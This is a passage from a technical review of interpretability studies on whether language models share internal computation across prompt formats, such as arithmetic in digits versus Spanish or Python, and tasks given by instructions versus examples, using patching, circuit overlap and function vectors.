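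Prompt variants meet this condition far too easily. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely have different final states in a transformer, given random initial weights and ordinary training. The final state therefore identifies the prompt. If $X$ is the problem, the digit state and the Spanish state each determine $X$ completely, so neither can add information about $X$ to the other. The two formats would meet the condition even if the model got every Spanish problem wrong.

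Almudévar and Ortega's second version of the argument avoids this by restricting readouts to a permitted set of functions, such as linear maps. Information is "usable" if a permitted readout can extract it. The guarantee still holds if permitted functions can map each representation onto the other without loss, and if applying two permitted functions in a row gives another permitted function. They score this condition by finding the best permitted map in each direction and taking the lower of the two shares of variance explained.

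They tested this on 58 image-recognition networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. For each comparison, they trained a map from one network's layer into another's and measured how much of the second network's accuracy survived. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. Accuracy often survived even when similarity was low. They did not test transformers, and they leave open whether the results carry over to language.

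For two prompts in one model, the model's later layers, rather than the researchers, determine which readouts are permitted. Those layers process both sets of activations with the same fixed weights, so the model can use a map from Spanish activations to digit activations only if its own layers apply it.

### Two prompts, one set of weights

Fixed weights rule out the difference between networks 1 and 2. If $h_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, everything after that layer is a fixed function of the states at all $T$ positions:

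$$\text{output}=F_{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell},\,h_2^{\ell},\,\dots,\,h_T^{\ell}\right).$$

If two prompts have equal states at layer $\ell$ at every position that later layers will read, each later layer receives the same input and produces the same result for both prompts, so the computation from layer $\ell$ onwards must be the same. But $F_\ell$ doesn't include the layers before $\ell$, so equal states don't show whether the model arrived at them in the same way.

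Exact equality is an idealisation. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts and found no two with the same last-token state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two of these states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. Nearly equal states lead to nearly equal results only if the later layers don't amplify the difference. If the variants differ in length, they can't match position by position, so nearly equal results would also require the later attention heads to give almost no weight to the extra positions.

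Identical activations at the final position don't show that a model performs the same computation on two prompts. Before the first layer of a Llama model, the final position of both "44 + 22 =" and "44 - 22 =" holds only the starting vector for "=". The cosine similarity is exactly 1, but the answers are 66 and 22. The states at "44" are also identical at every layer, because each position's state depends only on the text up to that point (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). The difference lies in the positions from the operator onwards, and later attention heads have not yet moved it to the final position.

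How late the final position receives information from the rest of the prompt affects what a similarity score there can tell us. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this timing in Llama-3-8B with sums of three numbers from 0 to 100. For the first 15 layers, the researchers replaced the state at each position with its average over other problems that had the same token there, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the final position attend to the rest of the prompt in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from zero). After that, it could attend only to itself and the start-of-text token. The reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right.

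In that model, then, equal states at the final position after layer 16 would nearly guarantee that the rest of the calculation is the same. Some arithmetic may remain at that point, since Naganna and colleagues' probes could first read the answer reliably at layer 19.

The experiment shows that two layers of transfer are enough for these problems, but the full model may use more. The same reduction worked less well for sums of two numbers, where it kept 85.4% of the correct answers in Llama-3-8B and 77.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Every number was a single token, and for a number with several tokens, such as "cuarenta y cuatro", the model probably has to combine them earlier.

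Equal states at layer 17 would imply the same computation in the 15 or so layers that follow, but at layer 31 almost no layers remain. Identical predictions also require identical final states, so similarity in the last layers is the weakest evidence about how the model reached the answer.

### Two illustrative cases

Suppose a model recalls a memorised answer when it sees 47 + 25 in digits, but when the problem is written in Spanish, it adds 7 and 5, keeps the 2, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. If both prompts ask for a numeral, the states at the final position could be almost identical from layer 22 onwards, because both contain "72" and little else that affects the output. The last ten layers would then perform the same computation for both prompts, even though the earlier layers got the answer in different ways.

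The states must have differed earlier, in something that the model's components read. Otherwise the same weights could not have recalled the digit answer and calculated the Spanish one. That difference might be small and therefore hard to see in a similarity score. An intervention could reveal it, since removing the carry would change the Spanish answer from 72 to 62 but not the digit answer.

In the opposite case, the states look different but do the same work. Let the digit state be $x+b$ and the Spanish state $x-b$, where $x$ has length 1 and depends on the problem, and $b$ has length 3, depends only on the format and is at right angles to $x$. The cosine between the states is

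$$\frac{1-9}{10}=-0.8.$$

Suppose no later component reads the direction of $b$, just as the neuron in the earlier example didn't read the offset because its vector was perpendicular to it. Both states have the same length, $\sqrt{10}$, so dividing by it before each layer doesn't introduce a difference. The later layers then perform exactly the same computation for both prompts. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, however, a constant shift changed the models' answers, so an offset can affect later computation.

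### When two explanations count as the same

Even a complete account of both routes wouldn't settle what should count as the same computation. Recalling 72 and carrying the 1 are both ways of adding, but they use different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a criterion for such cases in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define an interpretation as a simplified causal description of what a network does, and an implementation as any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Comparing whole sets of implementations helps because one circuit can fit several interpretations, and one interpretation can fit several circuits.

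Their test doesn't require researchers to know either interpretation. It has four steps:

1. Find each model's circuit for the task.
2. Alter components outside the circuit. The result is a variant that should still have the same interpretation.
3. Check whether the first model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to the second model's, allowing for linear transformations. Do the same for the second model.
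4. Repeat this $n$ times and count the total number of times, $s$, that a model was at least as close to its own variant.

The score, which they call congruity, is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

If the models share an interpretation, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants. A model is then closer to its own variant than to the other model in about half of the $2n$ checks, and congruity is near 1. If this happens in all $2n$ checks, $s=2n$ and congruity is 0.

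Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They built transformers by hand for six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same method, but averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the Mary-and-John example, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them.

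They also prove a limit on how far two interpretations can differ. Leaving out several error terms, it is

$$d_{\text{interpretation}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{activations}},$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of each interpretation. Similar activations therefore imply similar interpretations only when the interpretations are specific enough to keep these distances small. "It adds the two numbers" fits both recalling and carrying, so its implementations can be far apart and the limit says little. "It adds the units and carries" is more specific and rules out recall. Researchers have to choose the level of detail before asking whether two formats share an interpretation.

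To apply the test to the running example, researchers would treat the model on digit prompts and the model on Spanish prompts as two models. Sun and Toneva set a partial precedent by comparing GPT-2's next-token prediction with its performance on a parts-of-speech task. Researchers would need a separate circuit for each format, and both formats should require a numeral as the answer so that the outputs are comparable. As with the nested maps, they would have to test the linear maps on problems not used to fit them.

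The test assumes that changes outside the circuits leave the interpretation intact. This is a weak point because circuits varied a lot between resamples in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, so researchers could easily alter a component that matters by mistake.

A low score would also be hard to interpret. Each variant of the digit model has a few altered components but receives the same tokens as the original. The Spanish activations come from a differently worded prompt, so they reflect the change in wording as well as any difference in method. If a linear map can't remove the effect of wording, the digit model will nearly always be closer to its own variants than to the Spanish activations, and congruity will be near 0 even if both formats use the same algorithm. Researchers could check for this by first comparing two digit templates that other evidence suggests the model handles alike.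 If those also score near 0, the test is detecting differences in wording.

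## Testing for shared computation by intervention: arithmetic in several formats

If a model uses the same components to solve 44 + 22 whether the problem is written in digits or in Spanish, interfering with those components should change both answers in the same way. To test this, researchers locate the components that matter in each format, measure how much these sets overlap, isolate or remove the shared components, and transfer activations between formats. Two studies from 2026 applied parts of this procedure to arithmetic. One emphasizes a circuit common to all the formats it tested, while the other reports only partial overlap.

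### Locating the components that matter

Activation patching needs two prompts with different answers, such as 44 + 22 (the donor) and 44 − 22 (the target). Researchers run the model on the donor and record its activations. They then run it on the target, replace one neuron's activation with the recorded value, and let the model continue. If the output moves towards 66, the donor's answer, the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two problems.

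De Varda and colleagues measure that movement with the model's preference for one answer over the other. For a prompt $z$, with $\hat y$ as the model's answer to the original problem $x$ and $\hat y'$ as its answer to the sign-flipped problem $x'$,

$$m(z)=\log P(\hat y\mid z)-\log P(\hat y'\mid z),\qquad M(z)=\frac{m(z)-m(x')}{m(x)-m(x')}.$$

$M$ is 1 on the original problem and 0 on the flipped one. If $m$ were 6 for 44 + 22 and −4 for 44 − 22, and patching one neuron raised the second value to −3, $M$ would be 0.1, meaning that neuron alone would restore a tenth of the preference.

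Naganna and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from a prompt with another answer $r'$ into the original prompt with answer $r$. They score a neuron by its indirect effect,

which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IE}=\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)-1,$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after patching. If patching lowered the probability of 66 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised that of 22 from 0.01 to 0.03, the score would be $(3+2)/2-1=1.5$. The formula uses relative changes, so a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand would add 49.5 to the score without affecting the answer.

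Exact patching requires a separate run for every neuron, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient:

$$\mathrm{attrib}_i=\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and the gradient comes from the run on $x'$. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per problem. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line. If a neuron's activation rises from 1 to 3 and the slope at 1 is 0.02, its attribution is 0.04, even if the real effect levels off at once or grows much faster.

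Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched each one and kept the top 200. In the first stage they ranked neurons by mean effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effects vary between problems, although they say the ranking favours high and consistent effects. Favouring variable neurons may do little harm if, as they believe, each neuron handles only certain kinds of sum.

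De Varda and colleagues used attribution patching to find their circuits, and they scored the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. In a format where the model usually fails, scoring the correct answer would pick out components that could have produced it rather than the ones the model used.

### Tests of overlap, sufficiency, necessity and transfer

Jaccard overlap makes agreement look smaller than it is. If two sets have the same size and a Jaccard overlap of $J$, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is

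$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

A Jaccard overlap of 0.145 means that the sets share about a quarter of their members. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's neurons would share about 1% of their members, an overlap of 0.005.

Overlap alone doesn't show that the shared neurons do the work. To test whether they are sufficient, researchers replace the other neurons' activations with averages over many problems, which removes information about the problem at hand. To test whether the shared neurons are necessary, researchers average out only those. Naganna and colleagues measured what remained by dividing the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token. They placed this ratio, $nl$, between two reference points:

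$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{nl_{\text{circuit}}-nl_{\text{bad}}}{nl_{\text{good}}-nl_{\text{bad}}}.$$

The upper reference is the full model, and the lower one is a model with every attention head and neuron averaged out.

High values are easier to reach than they seem. If "66" scored 18 and "65" scored 20, the ratio would be 0.9, but the model would answer 65 and give 66 a probability of at most 12%. The reduced model also keeps all its attention heads and early layers, which the lower reference does not, so it might score well above zero even without any late neurons. The comparison with randomly chosen neurons is therefore more informative than the raw score.

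In a transfer test, researchers take a problem that the model solves in one format but not in another, and copy the shared neurons' activations from the successful run (the donor) into the failed one (the target). The donor poses the same problem as the target in the matched condition and a different problem in the mismatched condition. In a third condition, which Naganna and colleagues call random, they patched the same number of randomly selected neurons.

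### A common core in symbols, code and word problems

Naganna and colleagues could decode the answer with probes from layer 19 of Llama-3-8B in every format. In the two smaller models, the layer was also the same across formats (18 in one and 14 in the other). But the researchers trained a separate probe for each format, so these results show only that the answer becomes decodable at a similar layer, not that the formats share a direction for it.

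A probe can also read an answer that the model doesn't use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B using three-digit addition problems, half of which the model got wrong. The probes found the first digit of the correct sum over 90% of the time. They could read the operands at layer 5 but the sum only much later, so the probes were probably not doing the addition themselves. The researchers think the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer that it sometimes fails to turn into output.

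Naganna and colleagues compared the most influential neurons for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The three-way Jaccard overlap was highest when each format's list had 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as the lists grew. For Llama-3-8B, the set they went on to analyse, made up of neurons shared by all three lists, had 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operation. That is about 46 to 50 per layer from layer 16 onwards, out of 14,336 neurons in each layer.

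For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons brought faithfulness close to the full model's level at about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. It isn't clear how 500 fits with the paper's statement that the top 200 were retained. Faithfulness recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. Removing the shared neurons lowered faithfulness quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

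The way the neurons were selected partly guarantees the necessity result, since a neuron is on all three lists only if patching it has a large effect in all three formats. Highly ranked neurons from only one format's list would be a stricter control than random neurons. The sufficiency result is less circular, because the shared neurons could have been important and still performed far worse than the full model. But it applies only to the late MLP layers, because all earlier components and all attention heads were left in place.

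To find out what the shared neurons do, the researchers used a scheme from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). That paper argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a numerical pattern and promotes the matching answers. One neuron might respond to results between 60 and 70, and another to results that end in 6. Together they could single out 66 without any neuron performing the addition.

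In Llama-3-8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, averaged over the four operations. The share was 53.9% for addition and 20.1 to 24.8% for the other three operations. Exact agreement is a strict standard because neurons can have several labels. A neuron labelled for both range and final digit in symbols, but only for range in code, does not count as agreeing even though the two formats share one of its two labels. The average Jaccard overlap between two formats' labels was 0.75.

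Overlap by chance is also fairly high. When the researchers shuffled labels among neurons, overlap for addition was 0.32, compared with 0.70 for the real labels in the same analysis. (Their main table gives 0.83, perhaps because it leaves out neurons without labels.) Exact agreement after shuffling was at most 5.2% on average.

Some agreement may also come from the method, because the labels for results depend on which answers a neuron promotes, and the neuron's output vector is the same in every format. Shuffling labels between neurons doesn't correct for this.

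### Repairing the computation or copying the answer

In the transfer test, Naganna and colleagues copied activations from successful runs on code and word problems into failed runs on symbols, using up to 600 pairs in each direction. Patching about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. For division, transfers from word problems repaired about 90%, but transfers from code were less reliable and got worse with more neurons. Patching random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

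They conclude that a model fails in one format because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, and not because that format has a circuit of its own. But a successful donor already contains the answer. If $S$ is the set of patched neurons, and we ignore normalization and effects on later layers, patching changes the score of "66" by

$$\sum_{i\in S}\left(h_i^{\text{donor}}-h_i^{\text{target}}\right)\,v_i\cdot g(\text{66}),$$

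where $v_i$ is what neuron $i$ writes and $g(\text{66})$ is the unembedding vector. If the donor's neurons are promoting 66, copying their activations promotes 66 in the target as well. The target run doesn't have to add anything.

The labels make this explanation plausible. In the symbolic format, 79% of the labels for addition concern the result, and most of the rest concern the operands. The patch also covers layers from 16 to the end, well past the point where a probe can read the answer, so it could repair a failure whatever the cause, including a misread number or a mistake in an early layer.

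Mismatched donors, which carry a different answer, could help show whether a patch writes in the donor's answer or supplies numbers to a shared addition circuit. Naganna and colleagues describe this control in their methods, but they discuss only matched donors and random neurons in their results. Counting only how often mismatched donors make the model correct would do little to distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a wrong answer.

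It would be more useful to record which answer the model gives. Suppose the donor is 73 − 31 in Spanish (42) and the target is 44 + 22 in digits (66):

| Answer after patching | What the patch seems to have transferred |
|---|---|
| 66 | nothing that affected the answer |
| 22, which is 44 − 22 | the donor's operation |
| 104, which is 73 + 31 | the donor's numbers |
| 42 | the donor's answer, or both its numbers and its operation |

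Answers of 22 and 104 would be the best evidence of a shared computation, because the model would have combined something from the Spanish run with something from the digit run to produce an answer that is correct for neither prompt.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Llama-3 8B. Their 3,600 math word problems came from 1,200 templates. In one example, the donor problem is solved by 5 + 3 and the target problem by 11 − 7. They replaced the target's activation at the final position with the donor's, one layer at a time, and tracked the probability of three answers.

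At layers 13 and 14, the patch made 18 more likely, the result of applying the donor's operation to the target's numbers. From layer 15, where attention heads bring in the operands, 18 became less likely, while the donor's answer, 8, kept becoming more likely. By layer 18, the patch transferred the donor's answer almost completely. Separate patches of the MLPs also had their largest effect at layer 18, so the calculation seems to happen mainly there. The researchers call this sequence abstract-then-compute.

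This fits with a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, *a geometric calculator*, which describes a general addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons respond similarly in several tasks, including calculations with days and months.

These results suggest that the transfers in Naganna and colleagues' study, which start at layer 16, mostly inserted the answer or everything needed to produce it. This is an inference, because one study patched a whole activation at one layer and the other patched selected neurons across many layers. The early part of the patch may also have supplied operands that the target's later layers then added.

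Cheng and colleagues also replaced the numbers in a story with letters, so that the donor implied $x-y$, and patched its activation into a problem that implied 5 + 3. The probability of 2 rose relative to that of 8 from layer 13 and exceeded it at layer 15. The donor had no numerical answer to copy, so the model must have applied the donor's subtraction to the target's numbers. Donors with unrelated templates worked about as well as those with nearly the same wording, and multiplication and division also transferred into addition problems.

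This is much better evidence of shared computation than a repaired answer, but the donors and targets were all English stories. In the running example, researchers could patch from "x menos y es igual a" into "44 + 22 =" at layer 13 or 14. If the model answered 22, the Spanish prompt would have supplied a subtraction operation that the digit computation could use.

### How the operands reach the final position

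Even if the late neurons do the same work in every format, the earlier steps may differ. Mamidanna and colleagues studied a reduced version of Llama-3-8B that moves information to the final position only at layers 15 and 16. When they removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in those layers, the model kept 95.5% accuracy on sums of three numbers. Three of the remaining heads attended mainly to the first, second and third numbers respectively.

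They then gave the full and reduced models sums in other forms. The last column covers only the problems that the full model got right:

| Form of the addition | Full model correct | Reduced model still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| "The sum of 44 and 22 is" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add 44 to 22, you will get" | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 99.8% | 0.5% |
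| Python code with variables | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The short route works for direct requests in English but fails almost completely for stories and code. The Python prompt assigns the numbers to `a` and `b`, and the model must then compute `a + b`. To do this, the model probably links each variable to its value before the final position collects the information, and the reduced model blocks such links. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that stories and code need additional components to interpret the text.

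The full model may still use the same heads at layers 15 and 16 in those formats, but the experiment shows that these heads are not enough. Naganna and colleagues studied similar formats but left attention intact, and they leave open whether the routing of attention is also shared. Their claim that arithmetic is largely independent of format is therefore best read as applying to the last stage.

### Partial overlap in 13 models

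De Varda and colleagues compared each model's circuit for digits with its circuits for English, Spanish and Italian number words. They defined the circuit for each format as the 1% of the model's MLP neurons with the highest attribution at the final position.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with digits | Approximate share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
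| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

All three overlaps are far above the chance value of 0.005, and their order is the same in every model. But the study doesn't report the overlap between circuits found on two separate halves of the digit problems. Circuit searches give different results on different samples, so we don't know how much of the three quarters that doesn't overlap in English reflects a real difference.

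Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though the Italian correlation was not significant. With so few models, the approximate 95% interval for the English correlation is wide, from 0.34 to 0.92. The models also come from only six families, so they are not 13 independent cases, and general capability might increase both accuracy and overlap.

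The evidence within models avoids that difficulty. De Varda and colleagues used patching to check the earlier finding that models more often solved problems that engaged the digit neurons more strongly. While a model read a sign-flipped problem, they overwrote the digit neurons with their values from the original problem in the same format. The patch restored more of the original preference on problems that the model could solve. The correlation between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, significant in 32, and much larger than for random neurons.

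When the researchers used samples with 80% correct answers for every format in Llama-3.1-8B, each format's circuit, not just the digit circuit, predicted accuracy in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. They take this as a sign that all four formats use a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

They also write that arithmetic ability doesn't carry over to a new format when the circuit doesn't. An earlier error could cause both failures. If a model misreads "cuarenta y cuatro", the neurons that normally help to produce 66 may never receive a usable input, and their attributions will be low, even though they would still work with the right input. Low engagement would then be a symptom of the misreading and wouldn't show that the model has a separate method of adding in Spanish.

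### Why the two studies emphasise different things

| | Naganna and colleagues | de Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | symbols, code and stories | digits and number words in three languages |
| Problems | two numbers, correct answers only | two or three numbers, right or wrong |
| Layers searched | 16 onwards in the 8B model | all |
| Size of each format's list | 50 to 100 per layer at peak overlap | top 1% of the model's MLP neurons |
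| Overlap | across three formats at once | each format with digits |
| Main test | keep, remove and transfer | prediction of accuracy |

The formats probably matter most. In Naganna and colleagues' study, the answer is always a single numeral token, so neurons that promote "66" are useful in every format. Number words make the operands harder to read, and if the model also has to answer in words, the late neurons have to promote "sixty" or "sesenta". A search over all layers also includes neurons that process the wording, most of which a search from layer 16 leaves out.

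The comparison of solved and unsolved problems suggests that keeping only correct answers raises the apparent agreement. The thresholds for selecting neurons also affect it. The top 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is about 4,600, while 50 to 100 per layer over 16 layers is 800 to 1,600, and in Naganna and colleagues' curves, overlap falls as more neurons are included.

The results may even be close in size. If the 784 shared neurons for addition are those that appear in all three lists of 200 per layer, they make up about a quarter of the 3,200 neurons in each list. De Varda and colleagues found a similar share between digits and English and treat it as partial overlap. The figures aren't directly comparable, because agreement among three formats is harder than agreement between two, but the contrast between "shared" and "partial" is partly a matter of emphasis.

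Both studies count every neuron on a list equally, although a few may have most of the effect on the answer. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) instead tested what circuits can do. Each circuit is the top 2.5% of connections between the model's components. To apply the digit circuit to number words, they ran the model on a number-word problem and replaced the value of every connection outside the circuit with its value from another number-word problem. They took only the list of connections from the digit format, so this test can't insert an answer from a digit prompt.

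The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer over the other problem's answer.

| Task used to find the circuit | Calculations in digits | Calculations in English words |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Calculation in English words | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Spelling out a calculation without solving it | 0.41 | 0.42 |
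| Choosing a singular or plural verb | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Each format's circuit works nearly as well on the other format as that format's own circuit does. This supports a shared mechanism, even though the two circuits overlap only modestly. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap need not mean independent mechanisms, and suggest that a small set of connections may support several tasks.

But the spelling circuit, which does no calculation, also scored over 0.4. Much of the success across formats may therefore come from connections that read numbers or route information in general. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for calculations in words scored 0.26 on digits, almost the same as the spelling circuit's 0.25. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits supported arithmetic less, and so looked like a better control, when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task. A fixed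 2.5% probably includes connections that spelling doesn't need.

### From shared components to a shared algorithm

Some researchers go further and test whether a model implements a particular algorithm. Suppose they hypothesize that it adds 47 and 25 by adding the units, carrying a 1 and then adding the tens. Replacing the algorithm's carry with the carry from 43 + 25, which is 0, changes its answer from 72 to 62. If replacing the corresponding part of the model's activation with its value from 43 + 25 has the same effect, and similar replacements work for many pairs of problems, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the model.

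Finding "the corresponding part" is difficult. Researchers usually train an alignment map that turns an activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the carry. They swap the carry coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into an activation. They measure success as the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which is almost always true of the final states of transformers. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the problem, compute the carry itself, and select an activation that leads to the desired answer.

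They showed that this happens in practice. With non-linear maps, swaps in language models with random weights gave the predicted answer 100% of the time on the Mary-and-John sentences, even though such models can't do the task. They also found a match in the smallest trained Pythia models, which couldn't do the task either. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map gives some information about the model.

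Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial matches but assumes that the model stores its intermediate values linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide whether to impose this restriction. The problem affects any claim that two formats use the same algorithm if the evidence is that researchers could fit that algorithm to both. Patching individual neurons or whole activations avoids the problem because it involves no trained map.

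In the running example, fitting a separate map for each format would give weak evidence, even if both maps reached 100%. Researchers could instead fit one linear map on digit problems, freeze it, and use it to swap the carry in Spanish problems. They would also need to repeat this on a model with random weights. If the swap changed the Spanish answer from 72 to 62, and made similar changes on new problems far more often than in the random model, the two formats would share a carry that affects the answer in both.

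## The same task given by instructions and by examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt" poses the same problem as the list "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", but the two prompts have only the word "Egypt" in common. The arithmetic variants always named the operation with a plus sign or a word such as "más", but a list of pairs doesn't, so the model has to infer the task before it can carry it out. Researchers ask whether both prompts produce the same task representation, which is the set of activations that determine which mapping the later layers apply to "Egypt".

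Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two styles on 50 datasets of simple tasks, such as finding capitals, antonyms and translations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 84.6% of the queries correctly after ten examples and 85.1% after an instruction, but only 7.7% when it saw the query alone. On average, then, the two styles work about equally well. Individual prompts vary much more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms could differ by a factor of four between prompts. (This is a different group from the one that studied logic circuits in 15 formats.)

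### Function vectors

Davidson and colleagues built on a method from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. That study found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which it called a function vector. For the capitals task, the method works like this:

1. Collect prompts with ten examples that the model answers correctly. At the final position, average the output of each head $h$ over these prompts. Call the average $\bar a_h$.
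2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, as in "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Tokyo, Egypt:".
3. Run the model on an uninformative prompt $\tilde p$, but replace one head's output with its average. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_h = P(\text{Cairo}\mid \tilde p,\ a_h:=\bar a_h)-P(\text{Cairo}\mid \tilde p).$$

4. Average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the set $H$ of the 20 heads with the highest scores. The function vector for capitals is the sum of their averages on that task:

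$$v=\sum_{h\in H}\bar a_h.$$

5. Add $v$ to the residual stream at the final position of a new prompt, such as "Egypt:", about a third of the way through the network, and check whether the model answers "Cairo".

Because the averages come from many countries, the vector contains little about any one capital. This avoids the problem with the arithmetic transfers, in which the donor's activations could contain the answer. But the vector can still contain information about what kind of answer should follow, such as the name of a city. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain such information, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors. The vectors also triggered the task in ordinary text that did not resemble a list of examples.

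The method doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applied it to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 16 to 80 heads depending on the model's size. In Gemma 3, adding the vectors did not make the models perform the task without examples. A model may therefore have a common task representation even if the method finds no common function vector.

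### Different heads for instructions and examples

To extend the method to instructions, Davidson and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write instructions after seeing examples of each task, and kept the five that worked best. For uninformative instructions, they used random-looking strings of tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, matched to the real instructions for probability and approximate length.

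Adding one of the resulting vectors raised the best models' accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads that produced these vectors were mostly different from those that mattered for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in both Llama-3.2-3B models (one before and one after instruction tuning) and 4 in both Llama-3.1-8B models.

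Two random lists of 20 heads would share about $20\times20/672\approx0.6$ heads in the smaller models, which have 672 heads, and about $20\times20/1{,}024\approx0.4$ in the larger ones, which have 1,024. The two styles share about ten times as many. Even if the heads in the 8B models could come only from the middle 11 layers, chance would give an overlap of about 1.1. Still, in every one of these models, at least 13 of the 20 heads on each list are missing from the other.

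Some of that difference may come from the way the heads were ranked. The top 20 heads for examples had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as the top 20 for instructions, and Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions have a more diffuse representation. A more diffuse representation would make the top 20 for instructions less stable and lower its overlap with any other list. But the top heads for instructions changed little between short and long instructions and between the three kinds of uninformative text, so the list isn't mostly noise. The researchers ran each condition with only one random seed, though, so the overlap between styles can't be compared with the overlap between repeated searches within one style.

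The uninformative prompts also differ in what they leave out. Shuffled examples remove only the correct pairing, so they still show that the answers are capital cities, while a random Wikipedia passage doesn't indicate the answer's type at all. A head that signals "the answer is a city" could improve the model's answers a lot after the random passage and hardly at all after the shuffled examples. It would then appear only on the instruction list, even if it did the same thing in both styles.

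Davidson and colleagues also compared the average outputs of the heads that appeared on both lists. A head's output after examples and its output after instructions generally had higher cosine similarity in later layers. This could mean that the task representations converge, or only that both prompts require the same kind of answer.

### An asymmetry, and a control for strength

Davidson and colleagues tested whether instructions and examples rely on one mechanism by building mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one prompt style and recording those heads' outputs with the other. If the mechanism were shared, it shouldn't matter which style they used for which step. In most settings, however, accuracy fell less with instruction heads recorded after examples than with example heads recorded after instructions. The researchers infer that the instruction mechanism uses heads that play a minor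 part in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

They support this with the heads' scores, which the table gives as the average increase in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Example heads, tested on examples | Instruction heads, tested on examples | Instruction heads, tested on instructions | Example heads, tested on instructions |
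|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

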